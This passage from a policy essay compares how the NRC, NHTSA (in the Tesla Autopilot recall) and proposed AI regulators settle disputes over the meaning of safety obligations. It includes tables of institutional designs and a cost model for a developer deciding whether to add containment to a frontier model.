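The draft makes the compliance exception harder to use. Staff must show that the NRC would not have approved the owner's method if it had known of the error. They must also consider costs, though the exception still spares them a full backfit analysis. If more than ten years have passed since the approval, they should compare the benefits of compliance with its cost. The draft cites *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) as the reason for considering costs. In that case, the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental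 Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants. Miranda objects that correcting an error only restores the safety the public was already supposed to have, so its cost should not matter.

Under the draft, members of an appeal panel must not have worked on the original decision, and the agency must offer the company a public meeting at both stages. NRC staff who disagree with a decision cannot use this process but can dissent through the separate Differing Views Program. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) lists that program among those the agency has recently overhauled under President Trump's 2025 order to reform the NRC and speed up the deployment of new reactors.

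### Who decides what a defect is

A carmaker does not need NHTSA's approval before it sells a new model, so it makes the first decision about defects. Under federal law, it must notify NHTSA and recall the cars once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. NHTSA can investigate and reach its own conclusion. If the company refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hear the company's response, and order a recall.

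A carmaker can refuse to obey a defect order, and the government then has to sue. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a dispute over truck wheels that broke, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the trial judge decides afresh whether a defect exists. The government must prove a "significant number" of failures and show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Failures caused by drivers' misuse count if the company could reasonably have foreseen it.

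The government sometimes loses. In the 1980s it sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars, alleging that their rear wheels locked too early under braking. The judge ruled for the company in 1987, and the appeals court agreed a year later.

Refusing a recall is still risky. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations was about $130 million in 2023, a small sum for Tesla. But a company that loses must also recall the cars, and it cannot sell new ones with the defect until it fixes them. A public dispute also gives injured drivers evidence for their own lawsuits and may frighten buyers.

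### The Autopilot recall

Autosteer, part of Tesla's Autopilot, steers the car within its lane, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed nearly 1,000 crashes and focused on 322 of them, according to the trade publication Digital Dealer. In its closing report, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

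From October to December 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's "tentative conclusions" and Tesla's proposed software changes. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars, going back to 2012. Tesla wrote that it had decided on a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It described the defect cautiously, saying that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

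NHTSA described the same filing more firmly. It titled the recall "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) said Tesla had "concluded" that the controls may be insufficient. Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about how much a carmaker must do to stop drivers from trusting the software too much. Tesla emphasized that the driver is responsible at all times, while NHTSA had held since 2016 that a design that fails to guard against foreseeable distraction may be an unreasonable risk. The 1975 ruling on misuse supports NHTSA, but no judge considered how it applies to Autosteer.

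The remedy, which Tesla sent over the internet, added more prominent warnings, extra checks on the driver's attention, and suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of those recalled, had received the update by January 2026. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach such a high share of cars.

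In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the update. In its request for information to Tesla, NHTSA divided the remedy into five parts and noted that one, a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, was optional, so drivers who declined it kept the controls that the agency thought confusing. The opening documents record NHTSA's doubts, and it does not appear to have published a conclusion. Without an agreed definition of "sufficient", it is hard to say what evidence would settle the question.

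NHTSA's investigation led to far more change than the NRC's review did. After 28 months, nearly every car in the recall got new software, whereas Exelon did not have to change its plants. But another carmaker cannot learn from Tesla's recall how many warnings are enough, or what share of inattentive drivers a system must detect. The NRC's panel published an interpretation that the industry could cite the next day, even though it left the safety of the valves unresolved. The outcomes differed partly because Exelon needed a ruling and Tesla did not. Exelon faced a costly change to its plants and could get a decision within a year without going to court. Tesla could satisfy NHTSA with a software update, and neither side wanted to risk losing a trial over the meaning of a defect.

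### What AI regulators could borrow

The NRC panel's method would suit disputes over safety frameworks. The panel reconstructed what the reviewers knew in 2001 and asked whether the 2015 position was a correction or a change of mind. Someone with access to OpenAI's drafts and emails could ask the same about the February 2026 note on GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company said its framework had always had the narrower meaning. They would need to find out what OpenAI's staff understood in 2025, but would not need to measure the model's autonomy. Independent reviewers and published reasons would also help, although an AI regulator would have to withhold test details that could help an attacker.

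The backfit rule itself would be harder to adopt for AI because it protects an approval, and no state AI law requires one. It could apply in Europe if the AI Office examined a developer's framework, accepted a threshold, and later wanted a stricter one. But the rule depends on "known and established standards", and AI has few. If regulators had to meet that test now, developers could call nearly every demand a new interpretation, and early, lenient readings would be hard to change. Developers also need less protection than Exelon did, because a reactor's owner has to rebuild equipment it expected to use for decades, while a developer can often apply a new reading to its next model a few months later.

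The larger obstacle is that AI risks are harder to measure. Exelon and the NRC disagreed about what the valve tests proved, but they had the same data, and the agency could estimate how much a fix would reduce the risk of an accident. Nobody can yet calculate how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of an AI-assisted attack. The results of capability tests also depend on how hard the testers try, and some abilities, such as long-range autonomy, have only proxy tests. Agreed tests would not end disputes, since NRC staff drew opposite conclusions from the same valve data in 2001 and 2017, but they would at least narrow the disagreement to how much assurance is enough. The same question arises when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

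Regulators can reduce such arguments by publishing the test procedure in advance. In 1998, the appeals court in Washington refused to make Chrysler recall cars that had failed a government seat-belt test, because NHTSA had not told carmakers clearly enough where it would place the device that pulled on the belts. A developer that failed a capability test could make the same objection if the regulator had used an unannounced method of prompting.

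Tesla's recall is a closer technical match for AI, since a developer can also add safeguards to a hosted model remotely. The concept of foreseeable misuse applies well too, because developers know that people will try to trick their models into helping with attacks. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the safeguards withstand the tricks testers already know. A company could also fix a model without admitting a breach, as Tesla did.

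NHTSA's method of gathering evidence would not work for the gravest AI risks. NHTSA waited until hundreds of crashes showed a pattern, but an AI regulator cannot wait for a series of incidents that could each kill more than 50 people. It would have to act on test results and near misses, which are easier for a company to dispute. It also could not recall a model if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer could publish a safer version, but people who wanted the dangerous one would keep their copies.

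## Institutional designs compared

The table below answers the five questions for each dispute covered so far.

| Dispute | Who read the rule first | Who can override that reading | Court review | What the company does meanwhile | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework under SB 53 | OpenAI | A court, if the Attorney General sues | No agency ruling to review | Carries on | Up to $1 million per violation |
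| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | OpenAI | The trial judge | Appeals court defers on facts | Carries on | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and perhaps an order to change its testing |
| Laboratories and the FDA | The laboratories | The FDA, by regulation | Afresh on the law | Carried on, because the ruling came before the first deadline | Regulation of their tests as medical devices |
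| Developers and the European Commission | The developer | The Commission | Afresh on the law, lighter on technical judgments | Normally complies | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| xAI and California's training-data law | xAI | A court | Afresh | Has to post a summary | A suit under the unfair competition law |
| Anthropic and the Defense Department | The department | Federal courts | Afresh on the law, deferential on security risks | Stays out of defense contracts under one of two labels | Lost business |
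| OpenAI and the Garante | OpenAI | The Garante | Judge ruled only on the Garante's competence | Changed ChatGPT | €15 million, later annulled |
| Facebook and Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Facebook | The Federal Court | Afresh, with no deference | Carries on | Corrective orders and damages |
| Google, Anthropic and their voluntary promises | The company | Nobody | Usually none | Carries on | Bad publicity |
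| Exelon and the NRC | Exelon, with staff approval | NRC staff, subject to two internal appeals | Never reached | Appealed, and left its plants unchanged | An expensive upgrade |
| Tesla and NHTSA | Tesla | NHTSA, which must sue if the company refuses | Afresh | Carries on until a recall | A recall, penalties and a ban on selling defective cars |

The company interpreted the rule first in every dispute except Anthropic's, where the Defense Department decided what counted as a supply chain risk. American, European and Canadian judges all decide for themselves what a law means, so the standard of review explains little about whose interpretation prevailed in practice.

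The practical effect of a regulator's interpretation depends much more on whether it binds the developer during the dispute than on who wins in court. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to meet the reading of privacy law adopted by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, although a court later annulled the Garante's fine. Canada's Privacy Commissioner persuaded an appeals court that Facebook had broken the law, yet Facebook has never been under a binding order.

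Only the laboratories and Exelon obtained a ruling that settled the disputed words, and Exelon's came from inside the agency. Most of the other disputes are ongoing or ended without a decision on what the rule meant.

The first reading can also determine whether an authority hears about a problem. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Even the Commission, the most powerful authority in the table, can override a reading only if it knows about it.

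### One dispute under six designs

Suppose a developer's published framework requires extra containment for any model above a certain hacking threshold before staff use it widely. A new model exceeds the threshold. The developer says containment is necessary only if the model can also work unsupervised for days, and the developer's tests have not shown that it can. This condition appears in a paragraph about risks but not in the containment rule. Adding the containment would delay the model by several weeks.

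This resembles the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. It raises the questions of whether the framework includes the second condition and whether the model meets it. Six institutional designs would handle these questions differently.

| Design | First reading | Interim reading | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist office with rulemaking power (New York) | Developer | Developer, unless a regulation already covers the point | State court |
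| Outside auditor (Illinois) | Developer | Developer, until the auditor reports, and usually afterwards too | State court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Advance ruling (South Korea) | Ministry if the developer asks, otherwise the developer | Ministry, if asked | Courts |
| Interpretation by the issuing agencies (China) | Developer | The agencies | The agencies, in practice |
| Internal appeal panel (the NRC) | Developer | Agency staff, unless the appeal suspends their decision | Senior agency official, then a court |
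| Federal board | Developer | The board, if Congress lets it issue orders | Federal court |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's new AI office can make rules for all developers, but it cannot rule on one company's framework or stop a release. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. If the office had not acted before the dispute, the developer would follow its own reading of its obligations until a judge rejected it.

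Before a dispute arises, the office could require every framework to state all the conditions for a safeguard alongside the safeguard. A developer would then have to write "only if the model can work unsupervised for days" into its containment rule or lose the argument that this condition applies. Developers might object that the act leaves the choice of thresholds to them. The office could answer that they may still choose any condition, as long as they state it there, and the act does require frameworks to describe matters "in detail". New York courts decide pure questions of statutory meaning themselves but tend to defer where an agency's technical knowledge matters, so a modest rule of this kind would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

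The act also lets the office consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. With that requirement, its staff could ask about ambiguous sentences before anyone had test results to defend.

**Illinois's auditors.** Illinois's yearly audits of AI developers begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

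To judge compliance with the containment rule, the auditor would have to decide whether the rule has a second condition. This would be the first outside interpretation, but it could come a year after the model's release. The auditor might avoid the question, because it has to say whether the developer "substantially complied", and one disputed safeguard among dozens may not change that answer. But it must also describe any "material" deviations and the reasons for them, so a careful auditor would probably mention the dispute there.

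The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, but it does not have to accept the auditor's reading. The Attorney General would still have to sue. The act does not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year, which gives auditors a reason to accept any merely arguable reading.

**South Korea's advance rulings.** South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a company to check whether its system is "high-impact" before offering it. Under Article 33, a company that is unsure can ask the Minister of Science and ICT, who must answer and may consult an expert committee.

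The Korean procedure would not cover the imagined dispute as the act stands. "High-impact" refers mainly to where a company uses AI, such as in health care, energy supply or hiring, whereas the dispute is about what a model can do. Article 33 also does not cover the act's separate safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. A legislature could still copy the procedure. The developer would then ask, ideally before testing the model, whether containment depends on the second condition.

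The weakness is that developers can choose whether to ask the regulator. A developer that is satisfied with its own reading gains nothing by asking unless it can rely on the answer later. In American tax law, a taxpayer who obtains a private ruling from the Internal Revenue Service can generally rely on it, but other taxpayers cannot cite it as precedent. An AI regulator could publish its answers with company names removed, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess who had asked.

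**China's interpretation clause.** In 2022 China's internet regulator and three other government bodies jointly issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content. Article 34 gives those four bodies the power to interpret the rules. Under China's general regulations on rulemaking, their interpretations have the same force as the rules.

A similar clause in a frontier AI rule would settle the dispute over the second condition once the agencies interpreted it. Suing them would not normally suspend their decision. A Chinese court can refuse to apply a ministry's rule that conflicts with a higher law, but whether the ministry interpreted its own rule correctly is a separate question. The clause would cover only text the agencies had written, so it would not apply to a company's framework unless the rule incorporated it.

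Under *Kisor*, American agencies have much less power than Chinese regulators to interpret their own regulations, because a judge must find a regulation genuinely ambiguous before deferring to the agency's reading. The Chinese system is faster and more predictable, but a developer with the better reading has almost no way to challenge the regulator.

**An internal appeal panel.** Under the NRC's approach, agency staff would tell the developer to add containment, and an independent panel would decide whether the second condition had applied from the start. The developer would win if it had applied that condition to earlier models, and would probably lose if the condition first came up after the test.

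An AI panel would have to decide much faster than the 11 months in Exelon's case, with a deadline of a few weeks and a clear rule on whether the developer must add the containment while it waits. Since the dispute is about a safeguard, the sensible default is to require it during a short appeal. If the panel took a year, that default would give the staff nearly everything they wanted even when they were wrong.

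Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal board. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called in July for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

How much such a board could settle depends on its powers. If it can only advise, the developer's reading stands until someone sues. If it can issue orders, its own reading governs in the meantime. If it must approve each framework, it can also say what it understood the containment rule to mean when it approved the text. No outsider could do this for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because no outsider had to approve it.

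After *Loper Bright*, a federal court would still interpret the board's statute for itself, unless Congress expressly gave the board discretion over a term. The board might also have to go to court to impose fines, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks civil penalties. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI standards body modeled on FINRA might face the same objection if it tried to pull a model from the market.

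### What a wrong reading costs

The developer in the imagined dispute has to choose between adding the containment and acting on its own reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay would cost $20 million, the developer's yearly turnover is $20 billion, and it sees a 10 percent chance that an authority will both sue and win.

| | Maximum fine of $1 million | Maximum fine of 3% of turnover |
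|---|---|---|
| Largest possible fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine at a 10% chance | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Cost of adding the containment | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cheaper choice | Act on its own reading | Add the containment |
| Chance of a fine at which the costs are equal | None | 3.3% |

Under California's lower maximum fine, the developer saves money by ignoring the disputed rule even if it is certain to lose in court. Only a larger number of violations could change that, not a better interpreter or a faster judge. If a judge counted each day or each user separately, the expected fine would reach $20 million at 200 violations. New York and Illinois set higher maximums for later violations, which reduces the number needed but does not solve the basic problem.

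Under the EU's maximum fine, adding the containment would cost less than risking the penalty, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. At a 10 percent chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or 1 percent of turnover, before adding the containment became cheaper. Nobody yet knows how close to the maximum the Commission's fines will come.

High penalties also have a drawback. A developer might see a 25 percent chance that the authority sues and a 40 percent chance that it then wins, which together make a 10 percent chance of a $600 million fine. The developer would believe that the authority was more likely wrong than right, but would still pay $20 million to avoid an expected fine of $60 million. With penalties this large, the regulator's interim reading usually stands without a court testing it, which is a good reason to pair large fines with quick review.

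Whether developers would use advance rulings also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that asking costs a developer $5 million in delay and that it expects a favorable answer half the time. If it adds the containment only after an unfavorable answer, asking costs $15 million on average, compared with $20 million for adding the containment without asking. Under the 3 percent maximum, it should ask. Under the $1 million maximum, it can act on its own reading at an expected cost of $100,000, so it would not spend $5 million on an answer. If California copied the Korean procedure, developers might therefore hardly use it.

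These sums leave out lawsuits by injured people, damage to a company's reputation and many employees' desire to follow the rules. Those pressures probably explain much of the compliance with SB 53, but they are weakest when a rule is unclear, because a company with an arguable reading of it does not look like a lawbreaker.

### Proposals for a federal interpreter

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models under voluntary agreements, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

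In the imagined dispute, CAISI could test whether the model can work unsupervised for days, and the public would learn the result. That would be an improvement on February's argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, when outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own proxy tests. The developer would have to publish its response to CAISI's findings, but it would still decide whether to release the model based on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their obligations, but does not say which body would decide what an unclear obligation means.

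Under the blueprint, Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks. California's Attorney General and New York's office would then lose their role in interpreting safety frameworks. The effect on suits under general law, such as California's against OpenAI, is less clear, since OpenAI also says that companies should remain liable for severe harms.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Congress could preempt state law at once, while the tests and certified assessors would take years to put in place. The states could lose their power before any federal body could replace them. Khan also notes that OpenAI does not define "severe risk", although several of the proposed duties depend on that term, and that CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it measures.

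If a federal law displaced New York's office in 2027 and gave CAISI until 2030 to work out definitions, interpretation would return entirely to developers for three years. Khan's example of a slow definition is a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled what counted as a reportable incident.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted the Great American AI Act. The preemption clause is the most important part of any such bill for the state authorities that interpret developers' obligations. A narrow clause could displace state rules on testing models while still letting attorneys general sue over false statements. A broad one could end the Attorney General's power to enforce a framework at all. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a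 group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues for a narrow clause, and only if the federal law is strong enough to justify it.

Illinois already has an alternative to preemption. Its emergency management agency can accept compliance with a federal regime in place of the state's, provided the federal regime requires equivalent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates the Illinois act. The developer would have one set of rules to follow instead of two, but the state Attorney General could still go to court over what those rules meant.

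Anthropic and ARI would both give the government more power than OpenAI would. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. The government's interpretation would then apply during the dispute. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have the government set binding standards on a fixed schedule and allow it to issue emergency orders, subject to prompt review by a judge. Private verifiers would gradually take over much of the checking, but the government would still make the final decision on compliance.

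### Changing the text instead of the interpreter

Two other proposals would change what the parties have to interpret. In November 2026 California's government released recommendations that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for AI developers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds independent testing throughout a model's life and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom has already signed laws on independent verification organizations and on a public registry of AI auditors.

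Under this plan, a state standard could specify whether containment depends on a second condition, and a developer could no longer appeal to what it had privately meant. The state might draft its standard just as badly, but every company would face the same ambiguity and one ruling would settle it for all of them. The shutdown power would also give California the interim control it lacks under SB 53. In its comparison of laws up to June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, CSIS found that shutdown provisions had lost support among legislators.

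There is a serious case for keeping company-written frameworks. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, likewise defends letting companies design their safety practices while governments check them. Premature rules could entrench bad policy, and the evidence companies disclose should help legislators write better rules.

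This argument supports flexible thresholds, but it does not support letting a company decide after a test what its own words mean. New York could let developers set every threshold and still require them to state their conditions in advance. That rule would make frameworks more transparent, so it fits Bailey's approach fairly well.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes a related remedy for Europe. She argues that many supposedly technical decisions about safety are judgments, and that the AI Office has little control over the definitions it uses to enforce the law. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it counted a refusal to carry out a dangerous task as a success, assuming the model could have done it. Choosing to overestimate danger rather than miss it is defensible, but OpenAI did not have to identify this as a choice. Lena would have the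 AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points where such judgments arise, and have developers record their decision at each point and the principles behind it.

A taxonomy would help in the imagined dispute if it included an entry for the conditions that trigger each safeguard. The developer would have to take a position before testing, and any later change would be obvious. But the taxonomy can list only the choices that someone has foreseen. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its own framework was ambiguous, and a regulator might easily have missed the ambiguity too. The AI Office would also still have to argue about whether a recorded choice was adequate, because Martino Lena does not want the taxonomy to prescribe the answer.

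### Objections to a stronger interpreter

The more power one body has to interpret developers' obligations, the more the companies it regulates stand to gain by influencing it. New York and Illinois both charge developers for the cost of supervising them, so a handful of companies will pay for the offices that interpret their duties. People also move between regulators and AI companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and a ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts.

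Requiring a regulator to publish its readings with reasons is a better protection, because a competitor or a campaign group can notice when it favors one company. Private compliance talks, which the AI Office prefers as a first step, don't allow this scrutiny. For auditors, the main question is who chooses them. ARI would eventually have the government assign a verifier for each type of risk, which would remove the incentive to shop for a lenient one. Illinois leaves the choice to the developer. Capitol News Illinois reports that TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed even the Illinois version.

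Expertise is scarce, but the shortage matters less for some disputes than others. Deciding whether the containment rule has a second condition requires a careful reader and perhaps one engineer, while deciding whether a model can work unsupervised for days requires a testing team, computing power and access to the model. New York's office could soon handle the first question, but the second would be better left to CAISI, which, according to CSIS, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

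States hold most of the legal authority, while most of the technical knowledge is in Washington. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share developers' confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to build than a new private industry of assessors.

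Any additional step takes time, and developers can fairly say that a few weeks matter when a rival may release a better model every month. Much depends on whether the developer must wait when the interpreter is late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may go ahead if an evaluation is late, so an underfunded CAISI would have little effect. If nothing could be released until the agency answered, an understaffed office could halt releases across the industry. In the imagined dispute, a reasonable middle course would be for the developer to release the model on schedule but limit its use inside the company until the agency answered or missed its deadline.

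The hardest objection is that when one agency writes a rule, interprets it and punishes companies under it, the agency can prevent courts from overturning its reading. China's interpretation clause very nearly does this. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any power to restrict an AI model to come with judicial review, mandatory disclosure and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. In the United States, Executive Order 14215 adds to the danger, because the President's reading of "catastrophic risk" could suddenly replace a board's considered one.

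Judges can correct this only if cases reach them in time. A company facing an expected fine of $60 million will usually comply instead of suing, so no court considers the point. Legislators who want strong penalties and independent courts could let a developer comply under protest and get a quick ruling on only what the rule means. The developer in the imagined dispute would add the containment, lose up to $20 million, and learn within a few months whether the rule required it. Other developers would learn the answer at the same time, before their own models reached the threshold.
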